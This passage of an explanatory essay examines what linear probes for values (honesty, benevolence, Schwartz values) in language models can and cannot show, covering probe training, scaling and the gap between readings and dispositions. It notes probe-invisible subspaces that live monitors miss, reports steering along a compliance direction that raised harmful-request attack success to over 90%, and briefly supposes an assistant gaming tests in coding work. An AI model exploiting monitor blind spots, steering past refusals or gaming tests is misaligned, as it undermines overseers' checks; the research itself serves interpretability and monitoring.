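# Linear probes for values in language models: what a scalar reading can and cannot establish

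## Activations, linear probes and dispositions

A linear probe is a short formula that turns the internal state of a neural network into a single number. Researchers fit the formula to labelled examples, such as true and false sentences, and name the number after the property meant to distinguish the two groups. Probes for large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, have names like "truthfulness", "benevolence" and "sycophancy" (telling users what they want to hear). Because these names describe character traits, a high number can lead people to conclude that the model has the trait. How far that conclusion is justified depends on what goes into the number and on what it would mean for a language model to hold a value.

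### Inside the model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, often several dozen. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms each token's list separately. After the last layer, the model turns the last token's list into a probability for every possible next token. An activation is the list of numbers computed at one layer for one token. It is a vector, which can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the list.

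A layer does not replace the list it receives but adds to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. Leaving out some rescaling, the activation after a given layer is

activation after the layer = activation before it + attention output + MLP output

so halfway up the stack it equals the token's original list plus everything that the layers so far have added. Whatever a layer adds stays in the total unless a later layer cancels it. The lists run to hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. For a sense of scale, *Before the Choice* (2026), a study of what models represent just before they decide between options, captured 62 vectors of 5,376 numbers each from Google's open model Gemma 4 31B. All 62 came from the last token of the prompt, immediately before the answer.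 That makes a third of a million numbers for one token.

No single entry in the list of activations has a fixed meaning. Rotating the whole activation space and adjusting the model's weights to match would change every entry without changing the model's behavior. Researchers therefore look for meaning in directions through the space, which may combine thousands of entries.

A chat model writes one token at a time. It computes activations for the prompt, picks a token, appends it and computes again. Reading activations live means copying them out at a chosen layer while this loop runs. *Undercurrent* (2026), which presents software for attaching probes to working language-model servers, notes that the activation exists before the next token does, so a probe can in principle flag an answer before the offending words appear, which a text filter cannot do. The engineering is awkward because a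 server processes tokens from many users' requests in one pass, and the software has to track which request each activation belongs to. *Undercurrent* separates inline probes, which can abort an answer, from asynchronous probes, which only observe.

A live reading also depends on the text the model happens to generate, so a second run of the same prompt may give a different reading. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) varied the batch size and numerical precision of three models, which changes activations only by about as much as rounding error. On prompts, this moved the probes' accuracy by less than half a point and flipped fewer than one classification in a thousand. During generation, the same noise sometimes changed which token the model picked, and the probes' classifications changed almost only where the tokens had.

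### From an activation to one number

A linear probe computes

score = w·h + b

where h is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a fixed offset. The dot means: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the products. The probe works on a copy of the activation, and the model itself stays as it was.

Take a toy model whose activations have three entries, and a probe with w = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and b = -1. Two different activations give:

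- (3, 1, 5): 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 + 0 × 5 - 1 = 1.6
- (1, 2.5, -2): 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2.5 + 0 × (-2) - 1 = 1.6

The two readings are equal although the activations have little in common. The activations differ most in the third entry, which the probe multiplies by zero. The first two entries contribute 1.8 and 0.8 in one case and 0.6 and 2.0 in the other, which add up to the same total. Geometrically, w defines a line through the space, called the probed direction, and the reading measures how far along that line the activation lies. Anything at right angles to the line has no effect on the reading. If the third entry tracked whether the user could check the answer, an honesty probe with these weights would give the same reading whether the user could or not.

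*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) calls the part of the space that a set of probes cannot detect the "probe-invisible subspace". In the toy case it is a plane. In a space of 5,376 dimensions, a single probe misses 5,375. Each further probe recovers at most one, so ten probes would still miss at least 5,366. This loss comes with reducing the model's state to a number that a person can read at a glance, and it means that equal readings are no evidence that the model was in the same state.

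The weights and the offset come from the training examples, so the examples, and not the label, settle what the number tracks.

### Where probing came from, and why directions

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced probes under that name, for networks that classify images. They compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network, and wanted to know whether a given part of the model contained information about some factor. In ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, the error of their probes fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block of layers. Later layers cannot hold more information about a picture than the picture itself does, so the fall in error shows that the information became easier for a linear formula to extract. Language researchers then used probes to look for parts of speech, semantic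 roles and sentence length in activations. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), this work flourished between 2016 and 2019. Safety researchers later wanted probes more for monitoring than for diagnosis. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces this change, and its examples include probes for deceptive intent and for high-stakes conversations.

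All of this work relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the expectation that a concept lies along a direction, so that moving an activation that way means more of the concept. The best-known example comes from word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent single words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result near the vector for "queen". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives reasons to expect such structure in neural networks generally. Most of a network's arithmetic consists of multiplying by weights and adding, which naturally produces a larger output the better the input matches a template. A later layer can also read a concept stored along a direction in one step, whereas a more complicated encoding would take several. The paper adds that directions may help a network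 generalise from fewer examples.

The same work explains why a reading along one direction rarely reflects only one concept. A space of n dimensions can hold only n directions exactly at right angles to each other, but far more that are nearly so. A network can therefore store more concepts than it has dimensions, provided that few of them are active at once. This is called superposition, and it causes interference, in which one active concept looks like slight activity in others. A modest reading on a probe for honesty may thus come from another concept whose direction overlaps slightly with the probe's.

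The evidence for the hypothesis is mixed. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists sentiment, truthfulness, political perspective and sycophancy among the features for which studies have found directions, but it also lists counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. The strong version of the hypothesis, that every feature a network uses is a direction, looks false. The weak version, that some features are directions, is hard to refute because any failure can count as an exception. The survey recommends limiting each claim to one feature in one model, at one layer, on one set of data. It also separates two claims that researchers often conflate. A probe by itself supports the claim that a feature can be decoded from the activations, but not the claim that the model uses that feature to produce its output.

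In one case from the survey, researchers trained a small model on records of the board game Othello and then fitted probes to recover the state of the board. Probes that classified stones as black or white reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, while probes that classified them as "mine" or "yours" reached 99%. The activations encoded the board, but by whose stone it was rather than by color. Probes for values could have the same problem, because labels such as "honesty" and "benevolence" come from human moral vocabulary, and a model trained on human text may or may not use the same categories.

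### What "value" can name

Even when a probe finds a clean direction, the label "value" is ambiguous, because people use the word for at least three things when discussing language models.

A word such as "generosity" can name a concept that the model recognises in text. A model has the concept in this sense if it can tell a generous act from a mean one, which a person can do without being generous. If a user pastes in a charity appeal and asks for a spelling check, a probe for this concept should give a high reading because of what the appeal says.

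It can also refer to the model's evaluation of an option it faces, such as whether one reply is better than another or one task is preferable to another. Such an evaluation concerns the model's own choice and not just the subject of the text. It may still apply only to one prompt, and other considerations may outweigh it before the model acts.

The word "value" can also mean a tendency that governs behavior. People usually mean this when they ask about a person's values, and it is the sense that matters for deciding whether to trust a system.

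The values a model can identify, those it professes and those its choices express can differ. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, turned 3,000 requests for advice on Reddit into 15,000 multiple-choice questions, with each option expressing a different one of ten basic human values. When given a value and asked for the option that fitted it best, four models chose correctly 88.7% of the time on average, so they plainly had the concepts. The researchers then compared ten models' ratings of the values on a standard psychological questionnaire with the same models' choices in the scenarios when no value was named. The two profiles correlated at only 0.32, compared with 0.41 for the 47 people in the study. The figure for models should be treated with some caution because all ten made almost identical choices in the scenarios, so they amount to few independent cases. Multiple-choice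 answers are also only a proxy for conduct. But the gap is wide enough to rule out treating recognition, professed values and choices as one quantity, even though a probe trained on any of them could be given the same label.

### Dispositions

Philosophers call a tendency of the third kind a disposition. It is a tendency to act in a certain way across a range of situations, including ones that have not occurred. The usual example, which opens the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), is a glass that is disposed to shatter when struck. The glass is fragile even if nobody ever strikes it. Behaviour can be a misleading guide to whether an object has a disposition. A fragile glass survives a blow if it is packed well, and a styrofoam dish, which is not fragile in the ordinary sense, will break when struck if someone nearby hates the noise enough to tear it up.

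Human character is similar. Two bookkeepers may keep equally accurate books for twenty years, one because she is honest and the other because an auditor comes every quarter. Nothing in the books distinguishes them, but they differ in what they would do if the audits stopped. That difference exists even if the audits always continue.

Some philosophers also analyse wanting in terms of dispositions. On the account that *AI Wellbeing* (2025) takes from Robert Stalnaker, wanting something means being disposed to do things that would usually lead to it if one's beliefs are true. Narrow versions of the view require only dispositions to behave and to form other mental states, while wide versions also require dispositions to have conscious experiences. On a narrow version, one can ask whether a language model values honesty without first settling whether it is conscious. The question is then what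 the model would do across many situations, including ones where a false answer would please the user or finish the task sooner. Language models can also enact different personas, or characters, depending on the prompt, so a tendency of the default assistant may disappear when a prompt assigns it another role.

A disposition spans many situations, most of which never arise, whereas a probe reading comes from an activation in one of them. Suppose a panel beside a chat window shows "honesty 0.82" while the assistant is writing its reply. The number measures how far an activation lies along a direction that somebody fitted on examples and named "honesty". A person watching the panel wants to know whether to believe the assistant, but the reading by itself doesn't establish that the model is disposed to be honest. Barez and colleagues list "evaluating alignment or safety based on probing results"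 among the inappropriate uses of probes, although they think probes are valuable for detection and auditing.

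## How a value probe is trained and how its output becomes a number

Every linear probe computes w·h + b, so probes differ only in their weights w, their offset b and the activations h they take as input. Researchers usually get the weights either by regression, which fits them to predict labels on a set of examples, or by subtracting the average activation of one group of examples from that of another. Either way, a person or another language model first has to decide which examples show the value.

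### Schwartz's ten values

Many value probes take their labels from psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values, which sorts the broad goals people pursue in all cultures into ten kinds. The descriptions below condense the definitions in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (Han, Lim and colleagues, 2026).

| Value | What a person who holds it cares about |
|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action |
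| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty, challenge |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself |
| Achievement | Personal success, shown by competence that society recognises |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources |
| Security | Safety and stability of society, relationships and oneself |
| Conformity | Not upsetting others or breaking social norms |
| Tradition | The customs of one's culture or religion |
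| Benevolence | The welfare of people one is often in contact with |
| Universalism | Tolerance, and the welfare of all people and of nature |

Schwartz arranges the values in a circle, with compatible values such as benevolence and universalism close together and conflicting values such as benevolence and achievement on opposite sides. Some of the names have narrower meanings than they do in everyday use. "Benevolence" covers care for family, friends and colleagues, while kindness to strangers falls under universalism. A reader who doesn't know the scheme could easily mistake a high "benevolence" reading for general kindness.

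### Regression onto labels

When the labels are yes or no, the usual method is logistic regression, which turns the probe's score into a probability:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^-(w·h + b))

A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and large positive scores give probabilities near 1. Training starts from arbitrary weights and adjusts them to reduce a penalty. For each example, the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability the probe gave to the correct label. If that probability is 0.9, the penalty is 0.11, and if it is 0.1, the penalty is 2.30, so the penalty is largest for confident mistakes.

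In *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2025) trained such probes for all ten Schwartz values on texts written by GPT-4o. When they asked for texts with and without the value "security", the two groups differed in subject. Of the 25 most frequent content words, 22 were specific to one group, and those specific to the security texts included "online", "digital" and "financial". A probe fitted on these texts would partly detect the topics of computers and money. The researchers then asked GPT-4o to rewrite each security text so that the characters acted on the opposite value while the setting and sentence structure stayed the same. This reduced the number of group-specific words to 8, including "safe" and "secure". When they translated the resulting direction back into the model's vocabulary, the top word was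 "installing", ahead of "diligence" and "security". "Installing" could refer to burglar alarms as well as antivirus software.

Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, controlled the context more tightly. Their training texts describe 70 everyday events in four versions each, which differ only in the sentence that gives the person's motive. A high number then means that the text resembles stories in which a character acts from that motive, and nothing in the training refers to the model's own motives.

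When the labels are numbers, researchers often use ridge regression, which chooses the weights and offset that minimise

sum over examples of (label - (w·h + b))² + λ × (sum of the squared weights)

The first part measures how far the predictions miss the labels. The second part is needed because an activation has thousands of entries and there are often only a few hundred examples, so many sets of weights would fit the examples perfectly. The constant λ sets how strongly the second part penalizes large weights. A larger λ also pulls all predictions towards the average label, so the researcher's choice of λ alone can make the reading for a given text less extreme.

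Probes can be trained on different kinds of labels. In *BACH-V*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o's ratings, from 0 to 6, of how relevant each token of a text was to a value, and penalized the absolute size of the probe's weights instead of their squares. A probe trained on these ratings predicts relevance, and a sentence about a man without integrity is highly relevant to integrity. If the labels are personality scores of fictional characters, the probe predicts the score of whichever character the prompt describes. If they are utilities, which are numbers researchers infer from a model's choices to rank options by preference, the probe predicts an option's place in that ranking. Of these labels, only utilities concern the model's own evaluations, and they cover only the kinds of options the researchers offered.

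### Difference in means

The other recipe involves no fitting:

w = average activation of examples with the trait - average activation of examples without it

If the average activation is (5, 2) for responses with the trait and (2, 1) for responses without it, then w = (3, 1). Many researchers then divide w by its length, and most leave out the offset b. The examples are usually responses the model itself wrote, so they are closer to its own conduct than texts about other people are. What the reading measures still depends on how the two groups of responses differ.

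For instance, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) built a "wellbeing" probe in *Don't Ask* from a model's answers to 20 neutral questions. The model answered each question twice, once under a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) that told it to be happy and once under one that told it to be sad. The prompts also prescribed a style, with the sad one asking for heavy, subdued wording and no exclamation marks. The probe's reading therefore measures how much more a response resembles the happy-style answers than the sad-style ones.

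Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, compared a model's default assistant with the same model playing characters such as a ghost, a bard or a consultant. They drew up 275 roles, generated 1,200 responses for each and kept those in which the model took on the role. Their axis is the average activation of the default assistant minus the average over the roles the model fully played. A high reading means the response resembles the assistant's usual ones, whatever the assistant's values are. *Many Are My Names* (2026) uses a similar contrast between neutral prompts with and without a role-play instruction, and treats the result "only as a measurement scale", without claiming to have found the one true direction for a persona.

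Difference in means and logistic regression can give very different directions from the same examples. Difference in means gives the direction along which the two groups' averages are furthest apart, even if the examples within each group are widely scattered along it. Logistic regression favours whatever separates the groups most reliably, which may be a small but steady difference. In an extreme case reported by Wu and Shi, the averages for texts that stated an intent to harm and texts that stated concern for others were 20.6 units apart at the layer probed, but only 0.07 units apart along the logistic probe's direction. The probe sorted texts well because it relied on activation entries that hardly vary. Han and colleagues' logistic probes classified responses very accurately, but adding the probes' directions to the activations while the model ran (steering) changed its answers less than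 adding the difference in means did. A direction that sorts examples well may therefore be a poor description of how the model's activations change when it expresses a value.

### One coordinate in Gemma 3

A difference in means can also go wrong when one coordinate of the activation varies far more than the rest. In Google's Gemma 3 models, a single coordinate accounts for a large share of the activation variance. Martorell and Bianchi found that a plain difference in means often failed to separate held-out texts in these models, and that over whole ranges of layers it scored sad texts as happier than happy ones.

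A toy case with two entries shows how this happens. Suppose that between happy and sad training examples

- the first entry differs by 10 on average, with a standard deviation of 20 within each group
- the second entry differs by 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5

The second entry separates the groups better, because its difference is twice its standard deviation, while the first entry's difference is only half its standard deviation. But the difference in means is (10, 1), so the first entry dominates the reading, and the two groups are only about 0.5 standard deviations apart. A difference of 10 in such a noisy entry could be due to chance when there are only a couple of dozen training questions. If the difference is -10 in the next set of texts, the gap between the groups becomes 10 × (-10) + 1 × 1 = -99, and the probe ranks the happy texts below the sad ones on average.

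The remedy is to divide each entry of the difference by that entry's variance within the groups:

w for each entry = (difference of the averages) / (average variance within the two groups)

In the toy case this gives 10/400 = 0.025 and 1/0.25 = 4. The second entry now dominates, and the groups are about 2.1 standard deviations apart. On the second set of texts they are still 1.8 standard deviations apart, in the right order. With this correction, all 32 of Martorell and Bianchi's probes (four traits in eight models) separated the held-out texts in the intended direction. Wu and Shi avoid the problem by rescaling every entry of the activation to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 before they fit the probe. Both methods use averages or variances from the training examples, which may not suit other kinds of text.

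### Which layer and which token

Researchers can fit a probe at every layer, and they usually pick one by its performance. Martorell and Bianchi chose the layer with the largest Cohen's d, which is the difference between two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations. In the largest Gemma 3 model, which has 62 layers, this put the wellbeing probe at layer 27 and the interest probe at layer 48. Two readings that appear side by side may therefore come from different stages of the model's computation.

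The probes also varied in quality, with Cohen's d ranging from 1.54 to 6.29 across models and traits. If the readings follow bell curves, about 22% of texts fall on the wrong side of the midpoint at a d of 1.54, and fewer than one in a thousand do at 6.29. Martorell and Bianchi point out that these figures overstate the probes' quality, because the researchers chose each layer using the same 40 texts from which they calculated its d.

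Others combine several layers. Wu and Shi averaged each reading over every layer that met their criteria. One criterion was that adding an irrelevant sentence (the person acted "on a Tuesday afternoon") should barely change the reading. Averaging makes the result depend less on the choice of a single layer, but it can hide disagreement between layers.

The choice of token matters as much. A reading from the last token of a prompt reflects the model's state just before it answers, while an average over a response reflects the text it went on to write. Averaging can hide a short burst in a long response. If 5 tokens out of 100 give a reading of 8 and the others give 0, the average is 0.4, the same as if every token had given 0.4. A monitor looking for one dishonest sentence needs to tell these cases apart. For a linear probe, the average of the readings equals the reading of the average activation.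 But if the probe converts its scores into probabilities, averaging the probabilities of single tokens gives a different result from converting the average score.

Han and colleagues tested how the choice of tokens affects the direction. They computed value vectors from all tokens of the responses and from only the first, middle or last five, then steered the models with each vector while they answered Schwartz's values questionnaire, which has a six-point scale. In Qwen2.5 7B, the vector from all tokens of unprompted responses raised the score for the target value by 2.43 points, compared with 2.10 for the first five tokens and 0.13 for the middle five. In Llama 3.1 8B, the vector from all tokens raised the score by 1.42 points, while the vectors from the middle and last five lowered it by more than a point. The researchers conclude that information about values is spread over the whole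 response. An average over five tokens is also noisier than one over a hundred, which could account for part of the gap. Still, two probes with the same name, model and responses can have different directions just because they were computed from different tokens.

### No natural zero or unit

A probe's raw score has no standard unit or zero, unlike a temperature in degrees Celsius. Doubling w and b doubles every score without changing how the examples rank. The zero is also arbitrary. With w = (3, 1) from the example above, adding 10 to the first entry of every activation, with or without the trait, would leave w unchanged and raise every reading by 30. Real activations contain such constant components, so the sign of a raw score from a difference in means carries no information by itself.

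The probability from a logistic probe depends on how common the trait was in the training examples. If half of them had the trait, a reading of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1 that a message has it, assuming half of all messages do. If only one message in a hundred has the trait, the same evidence gives odds of 4 to 99, or a probability of about 4%.

One remedy is to state a reading in standard deviations from the average of some reference set:

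standardised reading = (score - reference average) / reference standard deviation

This shows whether a reading is unusual, but the result depends on the reference. Martorell and Bianchi compared readings at the token where a model begins an ordinary reply with readings at the token where it begins to answer a request to rate itself. The typical difference was 3.1 standard deviations of the ordinary-reply readings. The readings after the rating request varied only about a fifth as much, so the same difference would be about 15 of their standard deviations.

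Anchor texts offer a more concrete scale. Wu and Shi set the average score of texts that state a motive to 1 and that of texts that state its opposite to 0, and placed other readings in between:

anchored reading = (score - average of the 0 texts) / (average of the 1 texts - average of the 0 texts)

Readings can fall below 0 or above 1. A reading of 0 matches the average for texts stating the opposite motive; it does not mean the motive is absent. With anchors at raw scores of 1 and 6, a raw score of 3 becomes 0.4. If the researcher instead sets zero at the average for neutral texts, and that average is 2, the same raw score becomes 0.25.

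A third option is to rescale the reading against those of other roles. Lu and colleagues gave the role with the lowest reading a 0 and the role with the highest a 1. Along the main direction in which the roles differed, the default assistant was 0.03 from one end. Along each of the next nine, it was between 0.27 and 0.50 from the nearer end. This scale suits questions such as how unusual the default is among the characters the model can play, but the result depends on which roles are included. If the roles' readings run from 2 to 10, a raw reading of 8.4 becomes 0.8. Adding one role with a reading of 18 lowers it to 0.4.

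A displayed value of 0.8 can therefore mean any of the following:

| Scale | What 0.8 means |
|---|---|
| Logistic probability | Odds of four to one, given the mix of training examples |
| Predicted relevance from 0 to 6 | Almost irrelevant |
| Standard deviations | Above about 79% of the reference readings, if they follow a bell curve |
| Anchor texts | Four fifths of the way from the 0 texts to the 1 texts |
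| Range of roles | Four fifths of the way from the lowest role to the highest |

Two probes on the same type of scale can still be incomparable. Suppose a benevolence probe and a power probe both use anchor texts, and both read 0.8 for the same reply:

- For benevolence, the anchors have raw scores of 2 and 12, so 0.8 is a raw score of 10. The model's ordinary replies average 9, with a standard deviation of 5.
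- For power, the anchors have raw scores of -1 and 1, so 0.8 is a raw score of 0.6. Ordinary replies average -0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.2.

The benevolence reading is 0.2 standard deviations above the model's average, which is unremarkable, while the power reading is 7 standard deviations above it and would deserve a close look. A chart with two bars of equal height would hide this difference and suggest, without evidence, that the model is as benevolent as it is power-seeking. Comparing readings from one probe is safer if the layer, the token rule and the kind of prompt stay the same.

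### Values with and without a prompt

Many trait probes are built from responses that a model wrote when told to show the trait. Han and colleagues studied whether such responses give the same direction as responses written without those instructions. They collected 26,334 opening messages relevant to Schwartz's values from two large sets of real conversations between people and chatbots. Their main models were Llama 3.1 8B and two sizes of Qwen2.5. For each value, a model answered the messages once with an empty system prompt and once with a prompt, chosen at random from 500 wordings, that told it to prioritise the value. GPT-4o-mini then judged whether each response expressed the value. On a sample of 300 items, its judgments agreed with those of human annotators 91.5% of the time.

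The researchers averaged the activations over all tokens of each response and computed

value vector = average over responses that express the value - average over responses that do not

For each value and layer, they did this separately for the two conditions, which gave an "intrinsic" vector from the unprompted responses and a "prompted" vector from the prompted ones.

The "intrinsic" vector may partly track what users ask about, because without a value prompt, whether a response expresses achievement depends heavily on the question. In the example Han and colleagues print, the response that expresses achievement answers a user who wants a higher salary, and the one that does not answers a user who wants to stop judging themselves by their productivity. Averaging over thousands of messages removes the peculiarities of single questions, but not a systematic difference in subject between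 the two groups of responses.

The intrinsic and prompted vectors for the same value partly overlap. The cosine, a standard measure of overlap, is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and -1 for opposite ones. The cosines between these pairs of vectors were positive. The researchers isolated the unshared part of each vector by subtracting its component along the other. For example, if the intrinsic vector is (5, 0) and the prompted one is (4, 3), their cosine is 0.8, and subtracting the shared component from the prompted vector leaves (0, 3), which is 40% shorter. In the actual models, this step shortened the vectors by 32 to 73%.

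The shared part seems to carry most of the meaning of the values. When Han and colleagues plotted the ten shared directions in two dimensions, the result roughly reproduced Schwartz's circle, with related values close together. The directions in which the two kinds of vector differed did not form the circle. Steering results on the questionnaire, in English and with Qwen2.5 7B, also support this for the intrinsic vectors. Complete intrinsic vectors raised the scores for their values by 1.86 points on average, but only by 0.23 after the researchers removed the component along the prompted vectors. For the prompted vectors, the effect fell from 2.44 to 1.31 points, so their unshared part still had a considerable effect.

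The remaining part of the intrinsic vectors is associated with varied wording. Responses steered with it were less repetitive, and for achievement they often contained general words such as "provide" and "consider". The researchers also examined individual units in the MLP layers and had a language model describe what activated them. Units that contributed only to the intrinsic vector for achievement responded to mentions of personal projects, effort and setbacks, even where the text did not name the value. Units specific to the prompted vectors more often responded to stock terms, such as "warning" and "threat" for security.

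Subtracting the intrinsic from the prompted vector gives one difference for each of the ten values, and these differences were largely the same, with an average cosine of 0.476, even though some of the values are opposites. Han and colleagues suspected that the common direction reflected compliance with instructions, and tested this on harmful requests paired with system prompts that encouraged the model to comply. Steering Llama 3.1 8B along the common direction raised the success rate of these attacks from 13.3% to 97.2% on one standard set of requests and from 23.8% to 90.4% on another. For Qwen2.5 7B, the rates rose from 27.0% to 89.0% and from 52.4% to 83.0%. Steering along this direction also made models follow instructions about grammatical gender in translations more often, but it hardly helped with strict formatting rules that seemed beyond their abilities.

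This makes sense because all the responses used for the prompted vectors came with an instruction to express the value, so the responses that expressed it were also the ones that followed the instruction. Obedience was a confound, meaning that it varied together with the value, and the subtraction kept both.

### Reading a role-play probe as the model's own value

Suppose a company trains a "benevolence" probe on responses that a model wrote when told to be benevolent, and runs it on ordinary conversations. In the two-dimensional example, the first entry stands for what the intrinsic and prompted vectors share, and the second stands for compliance. Scaled to length 1, the prompted vector is (0.8, 0.6). An activation of (4, 0) gives a reading of 0.8 × 4 = 3.2, and an activation of (1, 4) also gives 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 4 = 3.2. In the second case, compliance contributes 2.4 of the 3.2, and a user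 could have raised it by giving firm instructions about an unrelated task. A model that helps people unasked may also get a lower reading than one that follows an order to sound caring.

Han and colleagues' vectors contain a hint of this problem. Their intrinsic vector for power had a cosine similarity of 0.03 with a direction for altruism that other researchers had extracted using persona prompts, while their prompted vector for power had a similarity of 0.23 with the same direction. Altruism and the pursuit of power have little in common as values, so the extra overlap most likely arises because the prompted vector and the altruism direction both come from a model acting on a prompt.

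The size of the problem depends on which responses are compared. The Assistant Axis compares prompted responses with unprompted ones, so its direction partly measures whether the model is playing a role. That is the purpose there, but it would be a flaw in a probe for benevolence. Martorell and Bianchi give the two groups opposite instructions, using happy and sad prompts. The model obeys in both groups, so the general effect of obedience should largely cancel, leaving the difference between two performances. Martorell and Bianchi accept that their probes may measure something closer to the emotion a text expresses than to an internal state independent of the conversation. A probe for benevolence built the same way would measure how benevolent a response sounds, judged by how the model acts when told to be benevolent.

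## What would have to be true for a reading to show a disposition

A company that runs a "benevolence" probe on its assistant would like to conclude from high readings that the assistant tends to act benevolently. That conclusion depends on five claims of increasing strength:

1. Availability: a linear formula can recover the label from the activations.
2. Specificity: the reading follows the named value, and not something that merely accompanied it in the training examples.
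3. Ownership: the reading concerns the model's own evaluation, and not the text, the user or a character in a story.
4. Use: the model's later computation depends on what the probe reads.
5. Forecasting: the reading predicts conduct across many situations, including new ones.

### Where the claims come apart

A probe can recover its labels without being specific to the property they name. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, discuss probes that Azaria and Mitchell had trained to tell true statements from false ones. The training statements included "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly", but no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Penguins cannot fly", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40 and 60%, about what guessing would achieve. The probes had recovered the original labels by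 something other than truth. They were small neural networks, but a linear probe can go wrong in the same way. Choosing examples carefully may not prevent this. Kumar et al. (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that a probe is likely to rely on other features even when the concept's own features would give perfect accuracy. A probe that finds nothing is also weak evidence, because it shows only that no linear formula recovers the property at that layer and token (Braun 2026, *Excess Separability*).

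Even a specific probe can read values that belong to someone other than the model. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) includes a story that a Claude model continued before its training as an assistant. Linda asks her former colleague David for a reference, and David, who secretly wants the same job, writes a lukewarm one. A perfect probe for selfishness should give a high reading here, but the reading would be about David. Other cases are harder to spot. Herrmann and Levinstein note that on any usable set of statements, "true" largely coincides with "believed by most Westerners". Similarly, the replies favoured by a model trained on people's ratings will largely be the ones most people would approve of, so a probe fitted on such cases could be reading the model's estimate of public opinion.

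A probe can track a model's own evaluation of an option by reading part of the activation that the model doesn't use to choose. Suppose a toy model picks option A whenever the first entry of its activation is positive. Its early layers also copy that entry into the third entry, which no later layer reads. A probe on the third entry would always report the model's evaluation of A correctly, but setting that entry to zero would change the reading but not the choice.

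A model may use a value in some tasks but not in others, so a probe can measure something the model uses without predicting its behaviour in general. For example, an assistant might weigh candour when it chooses between two replies to a customer, so that changing the probed direction changes the reply. In a long programming job, the same assistant might do whatever makes the tests pass. Readings would then predict its behaviour in customer chats but not in programming.

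A probe can predict a model's behavior even if the model doesn't use the direction the probe measures, just as a barometer predicts storms without causing them. For example, a "harmlessness" probe might predict refusals because it detects dangerous topics. Such predictions fail when the topic is no longer correlated with the value, so evidence that the model uses the direction is still worth having when predictions look good.

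How many of the five claims a person needs to establish a disposition depends partly on their theory of mind. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) describe interpretationism as the view that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them predicts its behavior well enough, so the claim about forecasting matters most to interpretationists. Representationalists also look for an internal state that plays the right part in producing the behavior, so they need the claim about use as well. Even that may not satisfy psychofunctionalists, who take the defining roles of mental states from scientific psychology. According to *AI Wellbeing*, they may deny that artificial systems have desires because the systems' internal make-up differs so much from a human's.

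### Harding's test for a representation

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria for when part of a language model represents a property of the input, such as whether a noun is singular. The activations must carry information about the property, the model must use that information, and it must be possible in principle for an activation to misrepresent the property.

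The information is the amount by which knowing the activation reduces uncertainty about the label:

information = uncertainty about the label - uncertainty that remains given the activation

A probe's expected loss cannot be lower than the uncertainty about the label that remains once the activations are known, so a successful probe gives a minimum for how much information the activations carry about the label. If two labels are equally common, the initial uncertainty is 1 bit, so an average loss of 0.3 bits on new examples shows that the activations carry roughly 0.7 bits or more. Harding adds that a single activation carries no information in this sense, because information depends on how activations vary with the property over many inputs. One activation is informative only relative to a way of decoding that whole pattern.

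To test whether a model uses information about a property, a researcher alters an activation so that probes for that property become less certain, while probes for other properties keep roughly the same predictions. If the model uses the information, its output should get worse in the expected way. For example, after "the man with the children", a model might give "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. Removing the information about number should bring both closer to 50%. A switch to "was" might also make the output worse, but would not show that the model had used the information about number. Harding requires the alteration to work on every plausible probe, because nobody knows how the later layers decode the activation and any one probe is only a stand-in for them.

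To illustrate misrepresentation, Harding imagines that BERT, an older Google language model, judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, perhaps because an activation wrongly marks "waltzes" as a verb. If so, changing the activation to mark the word as a noun should improve the judgment.

Philosophers disagree about whether this third criterion is necessary. *Representation in large language models* (2025) keeps conditions much like information and use but drops misrepresentation, arguing that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves. The possibility of error still limits what "information" can mean. On the philosopher Fred Dretske's account, which *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) discusses, a state carries the information that something is so only if it is so. If representing required carrying information in that sense, no representation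 could be false. Harding's statistical measure avoids this problem because activations can be informative over a thousand inputs and still be wrong about one.

For value probes, Harding's criteria cover availability and use, and the requirement to leave other properties unchanged helps with specificity. They do not cover ownership, because Harding limits the account to properties of inputs and to representations by parts of a system. A direction could therefore meet all three criteria for "this character is benevolent" without showing what the model itself values. The test for use also needs a standard for better and worse output. Grammar provides one, but for a value the researcher has to specify beforehand how a reply should change when the model has less of it.

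### From beliefs to values

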